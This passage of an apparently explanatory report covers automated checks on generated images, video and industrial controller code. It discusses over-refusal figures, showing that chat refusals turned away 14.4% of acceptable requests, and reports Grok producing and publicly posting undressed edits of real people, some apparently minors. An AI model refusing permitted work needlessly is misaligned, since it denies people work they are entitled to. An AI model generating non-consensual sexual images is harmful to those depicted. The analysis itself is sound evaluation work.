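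These detectors can't replace a check on the finished image. They need access to the model's internal steps, which hosted services usually hide. They may also reject images the user wanted. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that not every blend is a hallucination. A designer may want a chair halfway between two styles. Most of the evidence comes from simple datasets, and *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists reliable detection in natural images as an open problem.

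### Images that stand for real things

When an image represents a real product, a set of numbers or a patient's body, the gate must compare it with a reference from outside the image. None of the checks so far would detect the wrong armrests on a perfectly drawn chair.

When a generated image has to show a real product, such as a chair in a room, the safest approach is to let the model draw only the room and paste in the chair from a photograph. A program can then compare the chair's pixels with the original, which requires no judgement. If the model has to redraw the chair from a new angle, the check can compare the number of legs, the proportions and any lettering with the product's specification, but it may miss small changes in shape.

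**Charts.** A checker can read the values from the image and compare them with the data. Suppose the data for a bar chart are 40, 55 and 70, the axis starts at zero, and the tallest bar is 350 pixels high. The bar for 55 should be 275 pixels high. If it is 295, it shows 59, and the gate should block the chart even if the label above the bar is correct. Having the model write a short plotting program is usually better, because the program draws the bars directly from the data and the checks for code apply to it.

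**Scans.** Some medical software uses generative models to produce a clear scan from incomplete measurements. A checker can simulate what the scanner would have measured if the generated scan were right, and compare this with the actual measurements. This catches an invented tumour if it contradicts the measurements. But if the measurements don't determine part of the picture, scans with and without the tumour may fit them equally well. Sobieski and colleagues present their steering method as promising for keeping anatomy consistent in medical images, but an image can be anatomically consistent without matching the patient.

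### Images copied from the training data

Image generators also sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which may infringe copyright. To limit this in Stable Diffusion v1.5, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used Conf-Gen, their method for setting thresholds with a guarantee.

The experiment used prompts known to make the model copy a particular picture. A language model rewrote each prompt repeatedly, changing one more word or part of a word each time, and the generator drew a picture from every version. The score measured how strongly the prompt steered the generator, because unusually strong steering is a sign of copying. The gate released the first picture whose score was below the threshold.

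Ten people then judged each picture. They labelled it "bad" if it copied the original, "good" if it kept the subject without copying, and "medium" if it lost the subject. A picture's success was the fraction of judges who did not label it "bad". The "medium" label matters because a gate could avoid every copy by releasing only irrelevant pictures. The gate met its targets without doing this, and many of the released pictures were "good".

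The guarantee applies to the share of judges who don't object, averaged over all pictures. A 90% target is met whether one judge in ten objects to every picture or all ten recognise one picture in ten as a copy and accept the rest. A copyright lawyer would see these as very different results. The calibration prompts were already known to cause copying, so the guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts.

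### Providers' checks before display

The best-documented output gates for images look for prohibited material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from 2023, already mentions classifiers that may block a finished image before the user sees it. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) gives separate catch rates for the check on the prompt and the check on the image. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations and ran them in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws:

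| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Using two checks helps because they seldom miss the same images. Together they missed 3.9% of the violating images in standard mode, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent.

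The checks caught a smaller share of violating images in thinking mode, probably because the violations that remain in that mode are harder to spot. Slightly fewer violating images got through overall, however, because the thinking model turns many harmful requests into harmless pictures. Choosing a mode by catch rate alone would therefore let slightly more violating images through.

An automatic grader used the consensus of ten judgements to determine which images broke the rules. The table would omit any violation that both the grader and the checks missed.

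Rates from different system cards are not comparable either. Unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 got through on 0.9% of prompts in April 2026 and on 1.64% in September, when OpenAI tested the model again as a baseline for Images 2.5. The rate for the main version of Images 2.5 was 1.09%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 1.64%.

Like the card for Images 2.5, the one for Images 2.0 gives no rate of false blocks. The most recent figures come from March 2025, when OpenAI launched the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) reported results with and without refusals by the chat model, which can decline a request before any drawing starts:

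| | Unsafe results | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on prompts and images only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| With chat refusals as well | 2.9% | 14.4% |

For every 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable prompts, the refusals prevented 16 unsafe pictures and turned away 85 more acceptable requests. By the cost rule, the refusals are worthwhile only if an unsafe picture is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. In ordinary use, acceptable requests far outnumber harmful ones. If one request in 100 were harmful and the same rates applied, the refusals would turn away over 500 acceptable requests for each unsafe picture they prevented. The true number is probably lower, because test prompts tend to be closer to the border between acceptable and harmful than everyday ones. Still, many people would accept that many wrongful refusals to prevent the worst material, such as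 sexual images of children.

### Grok on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from the week ending 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

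The researchers estimated ages with Gemini, an ordinary vision-language model, after the images were public. X could have run a similar check before posting them, which would have caught some of the worst images. But checking the finished picture alone can't show whether an adult consented, because a real holiday photograph and a faked one may look the same. The check also needs to include the original photograph and the request. OpenAI describes checking these two together for malicious edits in Images 2.5.

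Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. One issue is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, as UK law requires. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the legal duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

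Within days, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that X also limited image generation to paying subscribers. X blocked some functions in countries where the content is illegal, but Storey notes in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that users might get around this with a VPN, which disguises their location. Charging for access makes abusers easier to trace but doesn't check any image.

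In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available on Grok despite the changes. An output gate stops only new images, so a company that adds one late also has to find and remove the images it has already released.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case, which covers only X, as open in October. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the law did not cover images a chatbot makes for a single user.

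## Checking generated video

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 images. Each could pass the checks for a single image and the clip could still be wrong, because some flaws appear only when a checker compares frames. Suppose a hotel-booking site takes a photograph of a room with two wine glasses on a table and turns it into a clip in which the camera moves slowly to the right.

| Flaw | Example | What the checker has to compare |
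|---|---|---|
| Objects merge | The two glasses become one | Earlier and later frames |
| An object vanishes | A glass disappears while the table is still in view | Earlier and later frames |
| An object changes identity | A glass turns into a candle | Earlier and later frames |
| Motion breaks physics | A glass slides along the table and nothing is pushing it | Several frames in a row |
| A new structure appears | The camera passes the edge of the photograph and finds a balcony | The photograph, and the real room |

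The balcony is the hardest to catch because it may look perfect in every frame and the photograph doesn't show that part of the room. To catch it, the gate needs either more information about the room or a rule against showing anything that isn't in the photograph.

### How many frames to check

Checking every frame takes a lot of compute, so many checkers check only a sample. If a checker samples one frame every 0.5 seconds and a glass disappears for 0.2 seconds, the chance that a sampled frame falls in the gap is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. A glass that disappears permanently is easier to catch, because the sample will usually include frames from before and after.

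Checking more frames catches more brief flaws but also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 0.1% of flawless frames, its errors are independent, and it blocks a clip if it flags any frame. A flawless clip of 240 frames then has a 0.999²⁴⁰, or 79%, chance of passing, so the checker blocks 21% of flawless clips of that length.

| Frames checked per second | Frames checked in ten seconds | Chance that a 0.2-second flaw is in the sample | Sound clips blocked |
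|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40% | 2% |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 24 | 240 | 100% | 21% |

Five frames a second looks best here, but only if the checker recognises the flaw in every frame that shows it. If it recognises the flaw in half of those frames, it catches 50% of these flaws at five frames a second and about 96% at 24, where each flaw appears in four or five frames.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the checker's errors won't be fully independent. A checker that mistakes a reflection for a third glass will probably do so in frame after frame. With the same error rate per frame, the share of flawless clips blocked could be anywhere from 0.1% to about 21%, so the designer has to measure it on whole clips. Requiring alarms in two adjacent frames would cut the 21% to about 0.02% if errors were independent, but it would miss flaws that last one frame and do little to prevent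 repeated errors such as the reflection.

Extra frames also help little if the checker can't interpret them. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on a mixture of real clips and generated clips with clear physical flaws, and measured how much more often it called the real ones realistic. For clips with a third-person view, the gap was 13.7 percentage points at one frame a second, 10.5 at five and 8.1 at ten. For untrained viewers, it was 24.9 points.

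Choosing the right frames can help more. In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 4 Argon whether objects in generated robot videos passed through solid surfaces. When comparing a clip with this flaw to one without, the model scored the flawed clip as more suspicious 78% of the time when given 16 evenly spaced frames, and 89% of the time when a geometric program picked the frames. The program rebuilt the scene in three dimensions and looked for moments when one object seemed to cross another's surface.

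In *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos*, Yadav, Kurian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for a good checking procedure. The best procedure from their main search scans the whole clip at two frames a second and short windows at four, then rechecks suspicious moments at eight. Mixing sampling rates this way is a sensible compromise, although it takes about 21 model calls per clip.

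### How HALLELUAI checks a clip

The travel company Expedia runs an output gate for clips made from photographs. *HALLELUAI* (Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate's four kinds of check, which range from simple arithmetic on pixels to questions for a multimodal language model.

**Frame statistics.** The gate converts the photograph and every frame to greyscale and measures four things:

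- **Sharpness** is how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. The gate compares the clip's first frame with its blurriest one. If the score falls from 500 to 300, the clip has lost 40% of its sharpness.
- **Brightness** is the average pixel value. The gate compares the darkest and brightest frames with the photograph.
- **Contrast** is the spread of pixel values, and the gate compares it with the photograph in the same way.
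- **Noise** is excessive graininess. The gate blocks the clip only if more than a small share of frames, such as 5%, are noisy.

These checks take little compute and are easy to explain, but they don't distinguish a fault from a change of view. For example, the sharpness score also drops when the camera moves from a patterned carpet to a plain wall.

**Optical flow.** The program RAFT estimates how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The gate averages only the fastest 15% of pixels, so a still background doesn't hide the motion. If a curtain fills 15% of the picture and moves 8 pixels per frame while everything else is still, an ordinary average would be 1.2 pixels, but the gate's average is 8. The gate then averages these values over the whole clip. It blocks clips with too little or too much motion, and clips in which the speed varies so much that the picture jerks.

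**Object tracking.** Another program, TAPIR, follows chosen points, mostly on the edges of objects, from the first frame to the last. The way these points typically move shows how the camera moved. If points near the left side move left and points near the top move up, the camera is zooming in. The gate compares the camera's movement with the movement requested in the prompt.

**Hallucination scores.** A multimodal model (GPT-4o in the published tests) first lists the objects in the photograph. It then receives the list, the photograph and evenly spaced frames from the video, and scores the severity of seven flaws from 0 to 10. The flaws are objects that merge, vanish, change identity or move impossibly, as in the hotel example; objects that split in two or blend into the background; and text that changes or becomes illegible. Each flaw has its own threshold. The model is instructed not to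 report an object as missing when the camera has only moved away from it.

A separate check compares each sampled frame with the photograph and blocks the clip if any frame contains a new object, even one that enters naturally or is revealed by the camera's movement. The rule would catch the balcony, and it makes sense for a company that could mislead customers by showing one. But clips with large camera movements risk being blocked, because the generator has to invent whatever lies beyond the photograph.

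When a clip fails, the system uses the reasons to generate a new version.

### HALLELUAI's results

Sakpal and colleagues tuned the gate on 58 clips, a small number for a design with 18 thresholds, so they were right to test it on other clips. The evaluation had three stages.

In the first stage, the gate and Expedia's creative experts independently assessed 146 new clips and agreed on 87% of them. The experts accepted 88% of the clips that the gate approved (its precision), but the gate blocked 26% of the clips that the experts accepted (a recall of 74%).

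The percentages correspond to about 44 approved clips, of which experts rejected about five. With so few clips, the true share of approved clips that are flawed could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%. Most wrong approvals involved small errors in objects, and the limits on motion caused many of the wrong rejections.

Sakpal and colleagues also compared the gate with four general models. DOVER and COVER rate the quality of videos that people upload. Qwen3-VL-8B and NOVA 2 Lite are multimodal models that received one short prompt and two frames per second of video. The last column of this table is calculated from the other three.

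| Checker | Precision | Recall | Agreement with experts | Implied share of acceptable clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOVER | 20% | 21% | 56% | 27% |
| COVER | 27% | 33% | 58% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 100% | 30% | 27% |
| NOVA 2 Lite | 25% | 74% | 34% | 27% |
| HALLELUAI | 88% | 74% | 87% | 36% |

Qwen3-VL-8B approved about 97% of the clips, so it filtered out very few. Approving every clip would have given a precision of 27%, higher than DOVER's.

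The last column, the share of clips that were acceptable, should be the same in every row if all five systems judged the same clips against the same expert decisions. Qwen3-VL-8B had 100% recall, so all its mistakes were wrong approvals. These made up 70% of all clips and 72% of the clips it approved, so it approved 70/72, or about 97%, of all clips. The other 28% of its approvals were acceptable, which is 27% of all clips. For every 100 acceptable clips, HALLELUAI wrongly rejected 26 and also approved about 10 unacceptable ones. If those 36 mistakes are 13% of all clips, then 36% of all clips were acceptable. Rounding can't explain the difference between 27% and 36%.

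The difference affects precision. If only 27% had been acceptable, a gate with HALLELUAI's catch rate and false block rate would have had a precision of about 83%, still much higher than the others'.

The comparison also favours HALLELUAI because its developers tuned it to their own experts' standards but used the other models without tuning. They didn't report how GPT-4o, the model inside HALLELUAI, would have done with the short prompt, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from HALLELUAI's design and how much from GPT-4o.

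In the second stage, experts reviewed 1,158 clips that the gate had approved and accepted 1,126 of them, or 97%. This rate doesn't show that the checks had improved since the first stage, because the system was now regenerating failed clips, so the clips reaching the gate were better. Experts may also look less closely when they know that every clip has already passed.

In the third stage, routine monitoring, experts reviewed a random 1% to 5% of approved clips. The acceptance rate stayed at 97%. The system has produced about 70,000 videos, and if the second-stage rate held for all of them, roughly 1,900 were flawed, plausibly between about 1,300 and 2,700. The published results don't separate minor flaws, such as a slightly warped lamp, from serious ones, such as an invented balcony.

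Both later stages covered only approved clips, so the only evidence on false blocks is the 26% figure from the first stage. The developers also evaluated their own system, using experts from their company. Even so, the results are useful evidence that a gate of this kind can work at scale. An outside reviewer could settle most of the doubts by judging a few hundred blocked clips as well as approved ones.

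### General models as video judges

A company without Expedia's resources might ask a multimodal model whether a clip looks right. As with images, the wording of that question seems to matter.

Zhang and colleagues asked ten models whether the behaviour in a clip was realistic or unrealistic, and the models mostly answered "realistic". Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the flawed first-person ones, although untrained viewers could easily see the flaws. Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference.

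Yadav and colleagues asked models to find the errors in a clip. With six fixed prompting methods, the models reported at least one error in 72% to 100% of real videos. Checkers tuned on generated clips did no better, flagging at least 99.5% of real videos, because almost all the clips they were tuned on contained errors.

Adding real videos to the tuning set solved much of this problem. The automatically designed procedure then flagged 7.5% of real videos and 83% of generated videos of impossible events. A retrained version of the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, flagged 15% of the real videos and 99% of the generated ones. But all the flawed videos in this test were generated and all the others were real, so the checkers may partly have learned to recognise generated video. A calibration set should therefore include generated videos without flaws.

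Some models also have trouble with the order of events. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), people and models had to say whether two frames of a sequence had been swapped. People were right 84% of the time, while two small open models scored 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible faults in generated video into 30 types, from odd textures to effects that precede their causes. Many of the 19 models tested were close to guessing on the harder tasks.

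Newer models are better at spotting flaws. In *RoboProbe*, Gemini 4 Argon ranked a flawed robot video as more likely to be flawed than a sound one 83% of the time, on average across the five types of flaw. For objects that appeared from nowhere, vanished or multiplied, it did so 92% of the time.

### Measuring whether motion obeys physics

Physical flaws are common in scenes that involve a lot of physics. Zhang and colleagues generated clips from real videos of events such as pouring, cutting and collisions, using five models including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Trained annotators found at least one flaw in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person ones. The flaws became easier to see as the action got faster, so these rates would be lower for a slow pan across a hotel room.

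One way to check a video's physics is to extend the yes/no questions used for images. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask first about the objects, then the actions, and then the physical laws.

Another way is to measure the motion. A dropped ball should fall about 1.2 metres in the first half second. If a program can estimate the scale of the scene and track the ball, it can compare the distance in the clip with this figure without using a language model to judge the video. The comparison must account for any slow motion.

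*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared measurements like these with a multimodal model's ratings of the same physical properties. The measured scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.14, partly because it gave the top mark 74% of the time. The model was fairly small, so a stronger one might do better. The benchmark still uses a model for some properties that are hard to measure, such as melting.

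The benchmark also suggests that a clip can follow its prompt closely and still get the physics wrong. Seedance 2.5, the best text-to-video generator tested, scored 92 out of 100 for following the prompt but only 30 for mechanics and conservation laws.

*RoboProbe* combines measurement with a model's judgement. Two of its five checks show how this works:

- **Contact.** An object should start to move only after the robot touches it. One program tracks the object to find when it moves, and another finds the frames in which the gripper is closest. A model then looks at close-ups of those frames and estimates the probability of contact. Motion without earlier contact counts as a flaw.
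- **Rigid parts.** A robot's arm bends at its joints, but the parts between them should keep their shape. A program finds the rigid movement that best explains how the points on a part have moved, and measures what is left over. If points on a 40-centimetre part are still 4 centimetres out of place, the error is 10% of its length.

With all five checks, *RoboProbe* rated a flawed clip as more suspect than a sound one 89% of the time on average, compared with 83% for Gemini 4 Argon alone. However, each check flagged between 8% and 18% of 130 real robot videos. If these false alarms were independent, a gate that blocked any clip flagged by at least one check would block about 48% of sound videos, compared with about 36% for Gemini by the same calculation. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds that weight the catch rate and the false alarm rate equally, so a gate would need its own thresholds,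 based on how serious each kind of mistake is.

*GEOPHYS* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation and uses no physics. It turns each frame into a list of numbers with an ordinary image-recognition model. These numbers tend to change smoothly in natural video, and a physical violation disturbs the pattern. The method scored 98.3% and 93.3% on two standard tests of physics violations. The link between a disturbed pattern and a violation is only statistical, though, and a harmless change such as a cut to another camera might also disturb the pattern.

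None of these methods can easily catch an error in a property that isn't visible. For example, a prompt might say that a box is full of bricks, but the video might show a robot lifting it with a motion that would be plausible for an empty box. *PhysicsLENS* (2026), a test with 439 robot clips, found that a plausible-looking clip does not necessarily reflect the right hidden property. The checker therefore needs the prompt as well as the video.

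### Hallucination in world models

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene if a machine takes a particular action. A robot can use one to try out a plan in generated video before moving. The danger differs from that of a misleading hotel clip because people might never watch the video, and a wrong prediction can lead directly to a wrong movement.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, such as walking, handling objects and playing arcade games. The model works in three steps. An encoder compresses the current frame into a code, a predictor uses the code and the action to produce the next code, and a decoder turns that into a picture. Hansen and Wang identified three ways for this to go wrong:

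- **The model misreads the scene.** Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may reproduce the walls of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction then starts from the wrong maze.
- **The model ignores the action.** The video looks plausible but would be much the same whatever the robot did. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the wrong actions and seeing whether its predictions get worse.
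- **The prediction drifts into an impossible event.** In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

They also found three warning signals that need no labelled examples:

1. Decode the predicted code into a picture and encode it again. A large difference between the two codes suggests a picture unlike anything the model has learned to represent.
2. The predictor reaches each code in several small steps. Measure how much its estimate of the final result is still changing in the later steps.
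3. Repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the usual amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 new sequences, each adjusted signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with how far the predicted video was from what happened.

A robot's planner could use these signals to reject a plan whose predicted video is unreliable. The planner would need a threshold, which its designer could set with a calibration set of predictions and real outcomes. Comparing repeated predictions misses an error that occurs in all of them, as it does with a language model's repeated answers.

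Hansen and Wang found that errors were concentrated in situations rare in the training data. Collecting 50 new runs per task, chosen to include situations with strong warning signals, made the model more useful for planning on ten unfamiliar tasks. Their model was small, with 350 million parameters, and all the tasks were simulated. They leave open whether the results hold for much larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

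### Scanning for prohibited content

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, depending on the category, the company's check on finished videos blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of acceptable ones. OpenAI tested the check with thousands of prompts written to provoke violations and a version of the generator that did not refuse harmful requests.

For violence and gore, it caught 95.1% of unsafe videos and blocked 3% of acceptable ones. If one video in 100 were unsafe and these rates held, about one in 2,000 released videos would be unsafe, and three quarters of the blocked videos would be acceptable.

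OpenAI also used stricter thresholds for users who might be under 18 and for videos in the app's public feed. A check for errors could also vary its threshold, for example with a stricter limit for an advertisement than for a private draft.

These figures are for OpenAI's Sora product, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The system card doesn't include the number of frames checked, so the catch rate for violations lasting a fraction of a second could be much lower than the average.

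## Checking generated programs for industrial controllers

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are industrial computers that run production lines, waterworks and power stations. They read sensors and control motors, valves and heaters. Language models can write PLC programs, and a gate can check each program before an engineer loads it onto the controller.

### The PLC cycle

While it is on, a PLC repeatedly reads all its inputs, runs its program once, and writes all its outputs. One pass is called a cycle or scan and often takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. The program uses the inputs from the start of the cycle, so a button pressed halfway through has no effect until the next cycle.

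Engineers write PLC programs in the languages defined by the international standard IEC 61131-3. Some of these languages use diagrams. Language models usually generate Structured Text because it looks like an ordinary programming language.

PLC code is harder to check than most code of the same length, partly because timers, counters and other variables keep their values from one cycle to the next. *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, by Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues, explains that even a simple timer can work in two ways. Suppose a timer should switch on after its input has been on for five cycles, and the input is on for two cycles, off for one, and then on again. A standard timer restarts from zero and switches on at the end of cycle 8. Timers in some vendors' libraries keep the two cycles already counted and switch on at the end of cycle 6.

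Vendors' versions of the language differ in other ways too. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) ran the same programs on two tools and found that one converted times to numbers in seconds and the other in milliseconds, because the standard leaves this choice to the vendor. A program that compares a five-second delay with the number 5000 would work only on the tool that uses milliseconds. Compilers can also reject correct programs. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that an open-source compiler rejected 31 of their 100 correct reference programs, mostly because of how the number conversions were written.

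Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Agents4PLC* that models have fewer examples to learn from because companies keep most PLC code private. They add that users often struggle to write requirements in the formal language a verification tool needs.

Whether a program is correct also depends on the machine it controls. Suppose a gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and the program waits 0.15 seconds before lifting. The program works with a fast gripper, but with a slow one the lift rises without the workpiece, even though nothing in the code looks wrong.

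### A reversible motor

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program that runs a motor in either direction. Each direction has a start button, and a third button stops the motor. Each direction also has its own heavy-duty switch (a contactor), and closing both at once can short-circuit the power supply. The model writes this:

```
FUNCTION_BLOCK ReversibleMotor
VAR_INPUT
    FwdButton, RevButton, Stop : BOOL;
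END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT
    Forward, Reverse : BOOL;
END_VAR
VAR
    StartFwd, StartRev : BOOL;
END_VAR

StartFwd := FwdButton AND NOT Reverse;
StartRev := RevButton AND NOT Forward;
Forward  := (Forward OR StartFwd) AND NOT Stop;
Reverse  := (Reverse OR StartRev) AND NOT Stop;
END_FUNCTION_BLOCK
```

The program compiles. `Forward` keeps its value between cycles, so the motor continues running after the operator releases the button. The model also included an interlock, so pressing reverse does nothing while the motor runs forwards. The engineer tests the buttons one at a time, and every test passes.

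The fault appears when someone presses both start buttons in the same cycle. Both outputs are still off when the program works out the two start conditions, so both are true and the last two lines switch on both directions. Both directions stay on until someone presses stop.

The missing requirement is "never forward and reverse together". In the notation of a model checker this is G ¬(Forward ∧ Reverse), where G means "in every cycle". The simplest kind of model checker tests it by searching every state that the program can reach:

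1. Start with both outputs off.
2. Try all eight combinations of the three buttons and record the outputs that each one produces.
3. Do the same from every new pair of outputs, until no new pairs appear.
4. If any pair breaks the property, report the inputs that led to it.

The report is called a counterexample. Here it is one cycle long: forward pressed, reverse pressed, stop not pressed, both outputs on. The repair makes each button block the other:

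```
StartFwd := FwdButton AND NOT RevButton AND NOT Reverse;
StartRev := RevButton AND NOT FwdButton AND NOT Forward;
```

The repaired program can reach only three pairs of outputs: both off, forward only and reverse only. With eight button combinations for each, there are 24 cases to check, and none of them switches on both directions. This proves the property for button sequences of any length.

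As with ordinary code, random tests would quickly find a fault like this one, because one in eight button combinations triggers it. But they could easily miss a fault that needs one particular sequence of combinations.

A program that never starts the motor would also satisfy the property, so the engineer needs other properties too, such as "if the motor is stopped and someone presses only the forward button, the motor runs forwards".

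Larger programs can have far too many states to list. Each extra on/off variable can double the number, so 40 of them allow over a trillion states. A three-second timer in a program with a 100-millisecond cycle can multiply that by 30. Modern model checkers use formulas that each represent many states, but they still often run out of time.

### LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) presented an early pipeline that combined a language model with outside checks. The language model planned the program, wrote it in Structured Text, and corrected it one compiler error at a time. The model checker nuXmv then checked the program.

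The pipeline's best-known result is a rise in the success rate, meaning the share of 40 test files that compiled, from 47% to 72%. Compiling is only weak evidence that a program works. As Liu and colleagues point out, the model checker also examined the design rather than the finished code, so the code could contain mistakes even if the design was correct.

Agents4PLC, which Liu and colleagues built later in 2024, checked the code itself. A tool called PLCverif translated each program into a form that a model checker could search, and the language model used any failures to repair the program. With GPT-4o, the full system produced code that compiled for all 23 test tasks, but only 10 programs passed verification.

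### SemaPLC

SemaPLC, from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, writes code for an existing project rather than as a separate piece. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe how it works:

1. It reads the project's variables and the interfaces of its existing program blocks.
2. A language model writes the new code and reviews it against a checklist. For example, every output must receive a value, and no alarm may leave equipment in a dangerous state.
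3. A compiler builds the code inside the whole project.
4. The system runs a test copy, sets its inputs, and compares its outputs with what the requirement calls for.
5. After any edit, all the checks start again. If a check still fails after two repairs, the system reports the task as incomplete.

One SemaPLC example comes from a coking refinery. The controller should use a setting of 500 when flow is low and 2500 when a sensor fails, with the sensor failure taking priority. SemaPLC's first program compiled but used 2500 in both cases. The system found the mistake when it simulated low flow, and the model corrected it.

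The developers tested SemaPLC with seven language models. On 117 standalone tasks, an average of 99.2% of programs compiled and 72.6% passed verification by PLCverif, which SemaPLC had not used while writing them. Without SemaPLC's tools and instructions, the same models averaged 85.5% and 55.3%.

A program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties. The tasks had about five properties each, so a program could fail one and still pass. For example, the faulty motor program would pass if it had five properties and broke only "never forward and reverse together". A gate should require every safety property to hold.

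The model checker also had trouble with timers. In a separate set of 1,293 programs, 32 contained a standard timer, and the checker could not prove or disprove any of their 174 properties. The verification score counts such results as failures, so it may understate how good the programs were. A gate has to treat these properties as unproven and test them another way.

The 65 project tasks were sections of industrial plants. On average, 89.4% of programs compiled within the project, but the average score for matching a reference program's outputs was only 52.2 out of 100. A program that didn't run scored zero. The score left out alarm outputs, which often matter most for safety.

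With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the developers added the checks one at a time. The output score rose from 23 with no checks to 30 with the checklist, 44 with the compiler and 54 with tests of the running program. The share of output checks that recorded a wrong value also rose, from 2% to 24%. Many of the earlier programs had never run or had missing outputs, so they had no values to compare, and the rise doesn't mean that the code got worse.

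### From compiling to correct behaviour

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, outside researchers Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these systems on 301 other tasks. They ran the generated programs alongside hidden reference programs and compared all outputs after every cycle. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of programs compiled and 72% matched the reference throughout.

They also ran SemaPLC with GPT-4o, an older model, so SemaPLC can be judged as an output gate. This version produced a correct program in 138 cases and a flawed program or none in the other 163. Its own checks accepted 75 programs, of which 6 were flawed. The gate cut the share of flawed or missing programs from 54% to 8%, but it accepted a program in only 25% of cases and withheld half of the correct ones. Some of the correct programs it withheld had failed a check, while others had no complete,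 up-to-date check when the system stopped.

Kim and colleagues connected generated programs to a simulated plant. After each cycle, the simulator moves the equipment according to the program's outputs and calculates the next sensor readings. The 100 tasks involve positioning machinery or moving workpieces, and each program runs under several conditions, such as a fast or slow gripper.

GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt without tools. Its programs completed easy tasks in 84% of runs but hard tasks, in which separate jobs share equipment or space, in only 25%. On the hard positioning tasks, 65% of runs broke a safety rule, for example by giving conflicting commands.

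The table shows how far the results fall between the first check and the last. The rows cover different tasks and models, so they don't show which system is best.

| Test | Passed the first check | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 23 tasks | 100% compiled | 43% passed verification |
| Tu and colleagues, 117 standalone tasks | 99% compiled | 73% passed verification |
| Tu and colleagues, 65 project tasks | 89% compiled | Scored 52 out of 100 for matching outputs |
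| Chen and colleagues, 301 tasks | 84% compiled | 72% matched the reference in every cycle |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.5 on 100 tasks | 98% had the right format, inputs and outputs | 62% completed the task with no observed safety violation |

Kim and colleagues also tested four pipelines built around GPT-5.5, including LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and SemaPLC. The pipelines completed the task in 53% to 63% of runs, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone. SemaPLC's own checks passed its programs for 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs completed the task in 58% of runs and broke a safety rule in 20%.

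SemaPLC's developers, by contrast, reported clear gains. Kim and colleagues had to adapt the pipelines and limit their budgets, which may have worsened the pipelines' results. Another likely reason for the difference is that SemaPLC tests a program by setting its inputs directly, without simulating how the plant would respond.

### Thirteen brake-control units

Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues, in a study led from Mälardalen University in Sweden, came closer to industrial practice. They verified 13 program units from a real brake control system that uses compressed air and electronics. The units handle tasks such as comparing readings from duplicate sensors and working out the state of the parking brake.

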